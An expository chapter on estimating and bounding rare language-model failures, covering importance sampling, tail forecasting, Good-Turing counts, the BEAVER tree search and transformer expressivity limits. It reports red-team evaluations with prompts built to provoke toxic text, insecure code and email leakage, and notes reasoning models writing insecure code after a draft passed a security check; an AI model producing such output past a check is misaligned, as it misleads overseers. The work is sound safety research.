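A failure can also be rare among a language model's answers to the same question, because the model picks its tokens at random. Suppose a model asked about old orders has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a query that deletes them. Plain sampling would take 10,000 answers on average to find one such query.

Importance sampling draws answers from a different model $q$ that produces the rare outcome more often, then corrects for the change with importance weighting, as in the shared test for two departments. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of answer $x$, and $h(x)$ is 1 for the outcome of interest and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

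$$\hat\mu=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

If the modified model deletes data in half its answers, and each deleting query is 5,000 times as likely as in the original, then 1,000 samples contain about 500 such queries, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is $500/5{,}000/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true chance, because the $q(x)$ in the weight cancels the probability $q(x)$ of drawing the answer. This requires $q$ to give a nonzero probability to every answer being counted.

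Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this to harmful answers. They shift the original model's internal activations in a direction associated with unwanted answers. They then bring the modified model closer to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities and by letting the original take over after a certain number of tokens. They use a tenth of the test requests to find the combination that should give the least variable estimates, then apply it to all the requests.

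The team first showed why such estimates matter. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models and measured the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 1.6% with one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely token, to 74.0% with 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request. For Phi-4, it rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

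Some of this increase could come from the AI judge that marked the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm across 10,000 harmless answers. An error rate too small to affect an ordinary score can therefore account for most of a rare-event estimate. Measuring that error rate would require people to check tens of thousands of answers by hand.

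The weighted estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The comparison used plain samples of 10,000 answers per request. One harmful answer in a sample of that size is compatible with any true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so the experiment can't confirm the method's much smaller estimates, some of which are below 1 in a billion.

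Rewording a request often changed the estimate far more than sampling error did, so an accurate estimate for one wording can't be relied on for another. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings.

### Why an unbiased estimate can mislead

Suppose the query-writing model can destroy data in two ways. It has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting rows and a 9 in 10,000 chance of overwriting a whole table, so the true chance that it destroys data is 1 in 1,000. The tester's modified model deletes rows in half its answers but overwrites a table in only one in a million.

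In 999 out of 1,000 evaluations with 1,000 samples each, no answer overwrites a table, and the tester reports a rate of about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. The apparent margin of error is about 6% of the estimate, because all the weights in the sample are similar. In the remaining evaluation, one overwriting query with a weight of 900 raises the estimate to 90%. The average over all 1,000 evaluations is correct, but a tester who runs one will almost certainly get the low number, with no warning that anything is missing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

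The estimate still supports a guaranteed lower bound if the tester fixes the modified model before sampling and the grader makes no mistakes. Since the estimate can't be negative and its average equals the true chance, it reaches 20 times the true chance at most 5% of the time. The tester can therefore divide it by 20 and claim, with 95% confidence, that the model destroys data an average of at least once per 200,000 answers.

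A useful upper bound is much harder to get. The tester could draw half of the 1,000 answers from the original model. If none of those 500 destroys data, the rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, but that bound is 60 times the estimate and no better than plain sampling would give. Blending the two models at every token, as Angell and colleagues do, gives every possible answer a nonzero probability under the modified model. But even with an equal blend, the weight of a 30-token answer can in principle reach $2^{30}$, about a billion. Their results are estimates without guarantees, and their method requires access to the model's parameters, which most outside testers lack.

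*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples only from the original model, so the tester doesn't have to build a modified one, and devotes more of the sampling to partial answers that look promising. The method helps only if an answer shows early signs of where it is heading, and it can still miss a dangerous answer that begins like an ordinary one. To rule out such misses, a method has to account for the probability of every answer it hasn't examined, as an exact search of the model's possible outputs does.

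### Rare outputs caused by rare inputs

In other cases the model behaves predictably on each question, but the questions that trigger a failure are rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied this case in transformers with one, two and four layers that always output the token with the highest score. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish text. For each source and model, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens that the model outputs on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

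Two of the methods use importance sampling on the inputs. The simpler one identifies which input tokens tend to raise the target's score and samples them more often, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The simpler method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, where interactions between tokens probably matter more.

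Both methods have to find inputs that trigger the output, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where this is infeasible. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits, and there is no practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string. But the chance of getting that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random, which gives about 1 in $2^{256}$.

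*Activation extrapolation* aims to make this kind of estimate from the model's internal activations instead of searching for an example. In the main version, the tester runs random inputs and records the activations just before the model scores its possible output tokens. The tester splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs produce about 4.3 billion artificial cases. The estimate is the share of these cases in which the target token scores highest. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

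Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. The recombination method came next, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that one source of error in recombination is that uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other. If two parts are never large on the same input, recombining them creates cases where both are large, which can't occur.

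Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true rates of other tokens, partly because many raw estimates were zero. A tester who doesn't know any true rates can't make this adjustment, so the methods would do worse in practice. None of the methods gives a confidence level. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the event being estimated was a single output token.

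### From the worst questions in a test to the worst in deployment

The company can test a thousand questions, but staff may ask a hundred thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst of the larger number will be. They call the chance that a given question produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one question in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

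$$-\ln Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-b}$$

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. The tester measures the elicitation probability of each test question, fits $b$ and $c$ to the ten highest probabilities, and extends the curve.

In this invented example, the curve fits the worst of 1,000 tested questions:

| One question in | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
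|---|---|---|---|---|
| has a chance of deleting data of at least | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Source | test | test | forecast | forecast |

The number of zeros halves with each step, from eight to four, two and one. Forecasts from ten data points are so sensitive that changing the second value from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would change the last from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 90.

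Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for dangerous information, generating 100,000 requests for each topic. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the data. Of their forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. In most of these experiments, the unwanted behaviour was one specific text, whose probability the team could calculate directly. A smaller experiment that sampled full answers also gave accurate forecasts.

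Forecasts that are too low a third of the time are not 95% upper bounds, which should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. They also assume that deployment brings more questions of the same kind as those in the evaluation, and an adversary who studies the model and changes tactics would break that assumption.

Angell and colleagues used their weighted estimates for a similar forecast. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into two parts and used the smaller part to accurately predict the highest risks in the larger one. Rewordings of the same request could land in both parts, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

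Without assuming a curve, a tester who samples 1,000 random questions can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% of all questions are riskier than the riskiest one in the test. Among 90,000 questions, about 270 could still be riskier, with no limit on how much riskier.

### Counting what has not appeared yet

A tester may also want to know how many different things a model can produce, including those it hasn't produced yet. Suppose the company counts the database functions its model uses in 1,000 queries. Functions that appeared only once suggest that the model can use others that didn't appear. I. J. Good developed a way to use such counts, now called the Good-Turing method, to estimate the number of unseen species in nature.

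Let $n_s$ be the number of functions that appeared exactly $s$ times. If each function turns up at its own steady random rate, the expected number of new ones in the next $t$ times as many queries is

$$t\,n_1-t^2n_2+t^3n_3-\cdots$$

If 12 functions were seen once, 5 twice, 3 three times and 2 four times, the next 1,000 queries should contain about $12-5+3-2=8$ new ones. For 100 times as many queries, the terms become very large, because each function seen twice contributes −10,000 to the estimate. Statisticians therefore use a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms but introduces some bias.

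Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, built a procedure called KnowSum on this estimator:

1. Ask the model the same open question many times, such as a request to name 20 theorems.
2. Discard invented names by checking them against reference sources.
3. Merge different names for the same thing.
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice and so on.
5. Apply the smoothed formula, with $t=100$, and add the result to the number already seen.

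After 30,000 requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo had named 868 theorems and GPT-4o had named 702. KnowSum reversed the ranking, with estimated totals of 1,064 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,189 for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o had more theorems that it named only rarely.

To check the method, the team hid part of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but they covered at most three times as many answers as the visible part, while the published totals extend the count a hundredfold. With the smoothing that worked best for most models, a theorem seen twice lowers the total by about 26 and one seen three times raises it by about 52. A single extra mention can therefore add nearly 80 theorems to the estimate, and the two models' totals differ by 125.

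The totals are estimates without guarantees, and they depend on the prompt. Clearer instructions and longer lists raised them, so the count excludes any theorem the model would never name in response to this prompt, even if it could state the theorem when asked. Li and colleagues also point out that a model can name a theorem without understanding it.

The company can get a confidence bound on how often staff will encounter a new database function. It fixes the list of functions after the first 1,000 queries, draws another 1,000 questions at random, and counts the queries that use a function not on the list. If there are 8, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of such queries is 1.4%. This doesn't limit how many unlisted functions there are.

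## Computing bounds from the model's output probabilities

A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can learn more about a single prompt than by sampling alone, which reveals little about answers that never come up. The tester can calculate the exact probability of any answer, then subtract the total for the answers examined so far from 1 to get the combined probability of all the others.

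### The tree of possible answers

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. Its root is the empty answer, each branch adds one token, and a path that reaches the end marker is a finished answer. As in the first section, the probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it.

The full tree is far too large to build. BEAVER, the program from the first section by Wadhwa and colleagues, builds only the most probable part:

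1. Start with the empty answer, which has probability 1.
2. Pick the most probable item that is still open, meaning an unfinished answer or a finished one without a grade.
3. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probabilities of the next token, and add the new branches. One such run is called a *forward pass*.
4. If it is finished, grade it.
5. Report the total probability of the passing answers as the lower bound, and 1 minus the total probability of the failing answers as the upper bound.
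6. Repeat until every open item has a probability of at most some tolerance $\epsilon$, or until the budget of forward passes runs out.

Suppose a user asks "How many orders shipped in May?" and the query-writing model only has to supply the condition that selects the orders. Each phrase counts as a single token to keep the tree small. The model starts with "shipped in May" 90% of the time and "ordered in May" 10% of the time. It stops after "shipped in May" 90% of the time and after "ordered in May" 70% of the time. Otherwise it continues with "and".

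| Forward pass | Branch expanded | New items | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty answer (1.00) | "shipped in May" (0.90), "ordered in May" (0.10) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "shipped in May" (0.90) | finished (0.81, passes), "and" (0.09) | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3 | "ordered in May" (0.10) | finished (0.07, fails), "and" (0.03) | 0.81 | 0.93 |

After three passes, the probability of a correct answer lies between 0.81 and 0.93, which is the sound bound listed in the first section. The difference of 0.12 is the combined probability of the two conditions that end in "and". The next pass would expand the one with probability 0.09.

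BEAVER needs fewer passes if its grader can judge unfinished answers. In this example, "and" can only remove orders from the count, so a query that starts with "ordered in May" will exclude any order placed in April and shipped in May, however it continues. BEAVER could therefore reject the whole branch as soon as it appeared, and the bounds would be 0.81 and 0.90 after only two passes.

### Why the bounds hold at every step

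At any moment, every possible answer has passed, failed or not yet been graded, and each ungraded answer belongs to exactly one open item. If the model always stops eventually, which a maximum length ensures, the answers that continue a branch have the same total probability as the branch itself. The true probability of passing is therefore at least the passing total and at most the passing total plus the open total.

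Expanding a branch divides its probability among its continuations, so it changes neither bound. Grading an answer either raises the lower bound or lowers the upper one, so the interval can never widen or move outside its earlier range. The bounds therefore remain valid even if the tester stops as soon as the result looks good, whereas stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound.

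The models in these tests have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER can't keep every branch. It drops the least probable ones but keeps the upper bound valid by assuming that they might all pass. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses an earlier program, LLMChecker, to verify properties of a cut-down model that can choose only among the most probable tokens at each step. If the cut-down model keeps 99% of the probability at each step, 30 steps keep only 74% ($0.99^{30}$). A proof about the cut-down model therefore doesn't cover about a quarter of the original model's output, measured by probability.

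### In what sense the search order is optimal

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always expanding the most probable unfinished answer reaches any tolerance $\epsilon$ in the fewest possible forward passes. Adding tokens to an answer can never raise its probability, so any method that starts from the empty answer and expands one unfinished answer per pass must expand all those with a probability above $\epsilon$. This search expands exactly those. At each length, fewer than $1/\epsilon$ unfinished answers can have a probability above $\epsilon$, so with a limit of 32 tokens and $\epsilon=0.001$ the search takes fewer than 32,000 passes.

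The theorem concerns the largest open branch, not the gap between the bounds. Suppose a model's first token either starts a long answer, with probability 0.6, or is a complete one-word answer that still needs its end marker, with probability 0.4. While the long answer's probability stays above 0.4, the search keeps following it and the bounds remain 0 and 1. Expanding the short answer first would cut the gap to 0.6 after two passes, but nobody can tell in advance which branches will be short. Many small branches can also add up to a large gap. In a worked example by Wadhwa and colleagues, a tolerance of 0.08 leaves a gap of 0.33.

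They also tried two other search orders, one that picks branches at random in proportion to their probability and one that favours parts of the tree where it has already found unwanted answers. Both needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many passes. On one task, though, the second order certified 73 prompts as safe, compared with 54 for the most-probable-first order, using about 30% more passes.

### Experiments with open models

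The first version of the BEAVER paper measured the capability to solve mathematical word problems that contain letters instead of numbers. The model had to write a formula of at most 32 tokens, and a program checked whether it equalled the reference formula for all values of the letters. The table shows the average bounds over 100 problems, with at most 100 forward passes per problem. The sampling method draws whole answers at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct answers it finds.

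| Model | BEAVER | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 34.3–35.6% | 34.1–43.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.5–43.9% | 35.6–70.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 40.4–42.6% | 38.4–54.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5–45.4% | 43.0–55.2% |

These bounds on benchmark accuracy have no uncertainty from run to run. They show that Qwen3 4B is the weakest of the four on these problems and that Llama is better than Qwen3 30B. The paper ranks all four models by their lower bounds, but the interval for Qwen2.5 overlaps those of Llama and Qwen3 30B, so its rank is uncertain.

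The revised version of the paper covers five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of unwanted answer: private email addresses, insecure computer code and toxic text. For each kind, the team drew 300 prompts that combine a request with instructions designed to provoke such an answer. They call a prompt *risky* if the upper bound on the probability of an acceptable answer is below 90%, *safe* if the lower bound is above 90%, and *open* otherwise. The table shows the combined results for the five models.

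| Task | Risky | Safe | Open | Open with the sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private email addresses | 768 | 641 | 91 | 96 |
| Insecure code | 592 | 214 | 694 | 889 |
| Toxic text | 969 | 218 | 313 | 1,172 |

Compared with the sampling method, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky on toxic text, 1.2 times as many on insecure code and about the same number on email addresses. Email addresses are short and the models repeat a few likely ones, so sampling finds them too, though it used 13 times as many forward passes. Toxic text can take countless forms, and the sampling method can subtract only the tiny probability of one complete answer at a time. BEAVER fails a branch as soon as its text becomes toxic, and this early grading probably explains much of the 7.6-fold gain.

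That gain is also measured against a method that must produce sound bounds. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of error could reach a verdict on many of the same prompts by ordinary sampling. The budget for toxic text, 2,500 forward passes per prompt, is enough for at least 78 answers of up to 32 tokens. If half of them were toxic, the one-sided upper bound on the probability of an acceptable answer would be about 60%, far below the 90% threshold.

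A model's safety on one task was a poor guide to its safety on another. Qwen3 4B was risky on 54 of the 300 toxicity prompts, compared with 281 for Gemma 3 12B. On insecure code the two models were close, with 103 and 117 risky prompts. Verifying one prompt took about two minutes for code or toxic text. By running 32 prompts in parallel, the team finished all 300 in under 25 minutes using one graphics processor, or two processors for Llama.

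### From one prompt to many

A sound bound covers one exact prompt. To extend it, Wadhwa and colleagues add a second stage that samples prompts:

1. Define a distribution of prompts.
2. Draw prompts from it at random.
3. Run BEAVER on each and count those it certifies as risky.
4. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval from that count.

Open prompts count as not risky, so the lower end of the interval is also a lower bound on the true share of risky prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the email prompts are risky for each of the five models. For toxic text, the lower bound ranges from 83% to 90% for three of the models, and is 26% for Qwen3 30B and 14% for Qwen3 4B.

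The upper end of the interval bounds only the share of prompts that BEAVER would certify as risky. For an upper bound on the true share, the tester also has to count as risky the open prompts, which BEAVER certified as neither risky nor safe. For Qwen3 4B, BEAVER certified 103 of 300 code prompts as risky and 54 as safe, so with 95% confidence between 29% and 86% of such prompts are risky. Most of that width comes from the 143 open prompts, so using more computation on each prompt would narrow the range, while drawing more prompts would hardly change it.

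The claim also covers only the chosen distribution. The code prompts combine each of 32 requests with 128 sets of instructions, for 4,096 prompts in all. At the reported average of under five seconds per prompt, BEAVER could verify all of them for one model in about five hours, without sampling. But 32 requests are a small sample for a claim about insecure code in general, however many sets of instructions accompany each.

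This procedure adds little to an estimate of the query-writing model's average pass rate. One sampled answer to each of 1,000 questions gives an interval about four points wide, with no loss from open branches. The search is more useful for claims about individual questions. Suppose the company wants to show that the model has at least a 90% chance of passing most of the questions its staff ask. One answer per question can't show this, because a model with consistent results on each question and one with erratic results can get the same score. If BEAVER certifies this for 240 of 300 randomly drawn questions, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the model meets that 90% threshold on at least 75% of staff questions.

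### Searching for unlikely answers

Expanding the most probable branches first is a slow way to find rare answers. For Qwen3 4B on insecure code, each tenfold reduction in the tolerance required about five times as many forward passes, and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 required 6,100. If that trend continued, finding answers with a probability of 1 in 10 million would take close to a million passes.

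Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but look for unwanted answers directly. They collect 64 unwanted and 64 acceptable answers to a prompt and compute the difference between the model's average internal activations on the two sets. They then favor probable branches whose activations point in that direction. They use half of the budget for this search and the other half to extend the most promising branches towards complete answers.

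The direction isn't guaranteed to guide the search well, but a poor search can only lower the bound, not make it false. Each unwanted answer that the search finds has an exact probability, and the sum of these probabilities can't exceed the sum over all unwanted answers.

With a budget of 1,000 tokens per test, the lower bounds ranged from zero to about 1 in 750,000. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no unwanted answers and gave upper bounds between about 4% and 28%. For one prompt at temperature 1, the true probability of an unwanted answer could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 2.4 million to 1 in 19. The upper bounds are high mainly because the samples were tiny. For example, an upper bound of 26% implies a sample of only 12 answers.

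A lower bound on the probability of an unwanted answer can show that a prompt is risky but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the search by Nazeri and colleagues and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, with about the same budget. On code, the search certified 12 prompts as risky for one model and 13 for the other, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. On toxic text, the search certified 6 and 20, and BEAVER 8 and 47. The comparison favours BEAVER because a prompt counts as risky only if unwanted answers have a probability above 10%, and the search is meant for much rarer ones.

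Lower bounds can be tight when the relevant answers are among the most probable. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how likely a model is to continue a passage from its training data almost word for word. One forward pass gives the exact probability of the original wording. But a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens, so summing all their probabilities is infeasible.

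The search keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, this gave a lower bound of about 1% on the probability of producing the passage or a close variant, 89% of the estimate from 10,000 sampled answers. The search took about as much computation as 20 samples. It works well because a memorised passage and its close variants have unusually high probabilities. It gives no upper bound because it doesn't keep track of the probability it discards.

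### Answer length

All these searches work best on short answers. If a model gives every token of its most likely answer a probability of 0.99, a 30-token query has a probability of 74%, and checking that one answer leaves the bounds only 26 percentage points apart. A 1,000-token report has a probability of about 1 in 23,000. The remaining probability is spread over an enormous number of slightly different reports, so the bounds would stay close to 0 and 1.

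Even with answers limited to 32 tokens, more computation narrows the bounds slowly. When Wadhwa and colleagues cut the tolerance for Qwen3 4B on insecure code from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the average gap between the bounds fell from 0.39 to 0.15 and the number of open prompts fell from 176 to 99, but this took 28 times as many forward passes. The certificate also covers only the first 32 tokens, because BEAVER treats an answer that reaches the limit as finished.

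Variety in how an answer can be worded has the same effect as length. A model can refuse a request politely in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability, so BEAVER often fails to certify a refusal as safe. For capabilities, too, a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer is easiest to get when the answer can be written in only a few ways, so a database query whose names and layout can vary is harder to certify than a single number.

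### Sampling settings and rounding

The main results are for temperature 1, where the software draws tokens with exactly the probabilities the model computes. Many systems use a lower temperature or allow only the most probable tokens, and each setting needs its own bound. The table shows how the results for Qwen3 4B changed when the team verified other settings directly.

| Setting | Insecure code (risky, safe, open) | Toxic text (risky, safe, open) |
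|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 103, 53, 144 | 52, 144, 104 |
| Temperature 0.7, most probable tokens only | 102, 189, 9 | 45, 234, 21 |
| Always the single most probable token | 85, 215, 0 | 31, 269, 0 |

Narrower settings leave fewer plausible answers, so the search takes less computation and more often gives a conclusive result. A company should therefore fix its settings first, then verify the model under those settings.

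Computers also round the probabilities, but the proof assumes a single, exact set. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with identical settings, the verdict changed on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts because the software returned slightly different probabilities each time. An error of 0.1% in the probability of each token could change the probability of a 30-token answer by about 3%. When the bound is close to the threshold, a strict claim needs a margin for such errors.

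### Reasoning models and tools

A reasoning model writes a chain of intermediate text before its answer, and this chain is often far too long for the search to cover. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sample a chain, treat it as part of the prompt, and bound the probability that an acceptable answer follows. That bound is sound for the sampled chain, but any claim about the original prompt again depends on sampling.

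They drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task. With a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, seven of the ten toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so a single chain would not have been enough to judge a prompt. Reading the chain isn't enough either, because among chains whose draft code passed the security check, the final answer was risky in 22% of cases for this model and 49% for a reasoning version of Qwen3 30B. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer.

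Tools also make the bounds harder to compute. If the query-writing model can run a query, read the result and try again, its next token depends on what the database returns. The tester can run every query in the tree on a frozen copy of the database, so that each has exactly one result. With a web search or a human user, the tree would need a branch for every possible reply, and the tester can't get the probabilities of those replies from the model's output.

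### Access and the grader

BEAVER uses the model's token probabilities, so Wadhwa and colleagues limit it to open-weight models and to developers verifying their own models. A customer of a closed model would have to rely on the developer's calculation or on an auditor with the same access.

A trained classifier scores each text for toxicity, and the team counts scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. This threshold defines toxicity, so a count of risky prompts is correct for the particular threshold used. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama 3.1 8B from 243 to 201.

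Early grading makes that definition stricter, because an answer fails if its text reaches the threshold at any point, even if the complete sentence would score lower. A sentence that begins with an insult and goes on to condemn it could therefore count as toxic. The upper bound would be sound for the probability that an answer never reaches the threshold, but it might be too low for the probability that the complete answer is acceptable.

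## Proving limits from a model's architecture and weights

An exact search of a model's answers covers only one prompt. A proof that covers all prompts has to use knowledge of how the model computes. The theorem that testers can miss a hidden block of failures doesn't rule out such a proof, because it applies only to testers who see nothing but the model's answers. A developer also knows the model's architecture (the fixed sequence of operations that turns input into output) and its weights (the numbers those operations use, which are learned in training).

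A limit that follows from the architecture holds for every possible setting of the weights, so further training can't remove it. A proof from the weights applies to only one model, but it can establish much more about that model.

### What one pass through a transformer can compute

A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that such a pass can compute nothing that a shallow circuit of threshold gates couldn't. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. In outline, the argument is:

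1. Within a layer, the model multiplies, adds and divides numbers, and some of the sums run over all $n$ tokens of the input. The numbers are short, with a length that grows only as the logarithm of $n$.
2. Threshold gates can do each of these operations in a fixed number of steps, even a sum of $n$ numbers. A longer input needs more gates side by side but no more steps in a row.
3. The number of layers is also fixed, so the whole pass takes a fixed number of steps however long the input is.

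Complexity theorists call the class of problems that these circuits can solve TC⁰.

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first, and each instruction in a list rearranges the cups. The task is to say where the ball ends up. One fast method merges neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million, so the number of rounds grows with the input while a transformer's number of layers doesn't. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that if shallow threshold circuits could solve this puzzle at every length, they could also solve every problem in a class called NC¹. Most theorists believe they can't, and if they are right, no transformer can solve the puzzle in one pass at every length, whatever its weights. The argument fails for four cups, because the rearrangements of four objects have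 an algebraic structure that allows a shortcut.

For this puzzle, the limit also applies to average accuracy, by a trick like the one for multiplication. Any list of instructions can be disguised by adding a random rearrangement after each instruction, undoing it at the start of the next, and merging these additions into the instructions. The disguised list is completely random, and its result differs from the original only by the last random rearrangement, which can be undone at the end. A circuit that solved 90% of random lists could therefore solve any list by a majority vote over several disguises. So, under a slightly stronger conjecture, no transformer can maintain 90% accuracy in one pass as the lists grow.

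In practice the limit is weak. A 100-layer model that used three layers for each round of merging could handle a million instructions in 60 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for puzzles of this kind. For any fixed length, a big enough shallow circuit could contain a table of all the answers. The limit therefore gives no accuracy figure for a particular model, and no length at which the model has to fail.

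### Step-by-step reasoning and tools

A model that writes intermediate text gets another pass for every token, and each pass can read what earlier passes produced. It can solve the cup puzzle by writing down the arrangement after every instruction. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much this helps a slightly idealised transformer. If the number of intermediate tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve the cup puzzle and every other problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If it grows as some power of the length, the model can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

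Tools remove the limit even more easily. Suppose someone pastes the company's reporting lines into a prompt and asks whether one employee reports to another, directly or through other managers. Following a chain of any length is another problem that theorists believe shallow circuits can't solve. But the query-writing model can write a short recursive query and have the database follow the chain.

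An architectural limit can therefore support a claim that a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, at least for very long inputs, but not an upper bound on what the model can do when it reasons at length or runs code. Results about an architecture also don't give lower bounds, because they concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may never find that setting.

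### Cropley's ceiling on creativity

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, claimed a much broader limit in 2025. According to Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, Cropley defines the creativity of an output as its effectiveness $E$ times its novelty $N$, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For language models, he treats a probable token as effective and an improbable one as novel, so that $N=1-E$. Then

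$$C=E(1-E)=\tfrac14-\left(E-\tfrac12\right)^2\le\tfrac14$$

He places 0.25 at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional work, and concludes that language models cannot cross it under current design principles.

The algebra is correct, but the ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that $E$ and $N$ add up to 1. If they could add up to 1.6, the same calculation would give a ceiling of 0.64, and if both could reach 1, there would be no ceiling. Cropley's example shows why the assumption is doubtful. After "The cat sat on the", he contrasts the predictable "mat" with nonsense such as "red wrench". "Piano" is also improbable, but it makes a sensible sentence. If its probability is 1%, the formula gives it an effectiveness of 0.01, although readers would rate it far higher.

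Probability is also a poor measure of effectiveness in the database example. The model selects the shipping-date column 70% of the time, and would do so whether or not the user meant that column.

The score also depends on how much text the formula is applied to. In a long report, every token can be highly probable although the report as a whole is very improbable. The report would then score as highly effective and hardly novel token by token, but as highly novel and hardly effective when scored as a whole. The same two formulas would also limit a novelist to 0.25, since a novelist's words have probabilities too, so the formula doesn't separate people from machines.

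Dolan mentions some of these limitations, including the simplified definition of novelty and the assumption of simple sampling. He also reports that Cropley cites other studies as empirical support, in which AI-written stories and solutions ranked around the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. Those rankings are evidence about the models in those studies, and a blind comparison with professionals could test whether the result holds for newer models. A proof of the ceiling would have to show that no language model output can be both rare and good by readers' standards.

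### Proving that a model finds the largest of four numbers

Researchers have to use a trained model's weights to prove anything specific about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for tiny transformers that receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. Each transformer has one layer and, going by its dimensions, 8,320 weights. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points. The models' average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs was 99.92%.

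Running a model on every possible input proves its accuracy, but the proof is long. To find shorter proofs, the team used mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers a network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. These models assign about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next lower integer, then copy whatever they attend to. Given 12, 40, 7 and 31, a model assigns tens of thousands of times as much attention to 40 as to 31, and outputs 40.

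One shorter proof exploits the way attention combines its inputs. The model is right if the score of the largest number beats every rival's score. After multiplication by a positive factor, the gap between two scores is a sum with one term for each position in the list. Fix the largest number at 40 and the last at 31. If $g(x)$ is the term for another number $x$, then leaving aside the order of the list,

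$$g(12)+g(7)=\tfrac12\big[2g(12)+2g(7)\big]$$

So if the model is right when both remaining numbers are 12 and when both are 7, it is also right when one is 12 and the other is 7. The proof only has to check lists with at most three different numbers, and it assumes they are in the order least favorable to the model. It can also reuse most of the arithmetic from one list to the next.

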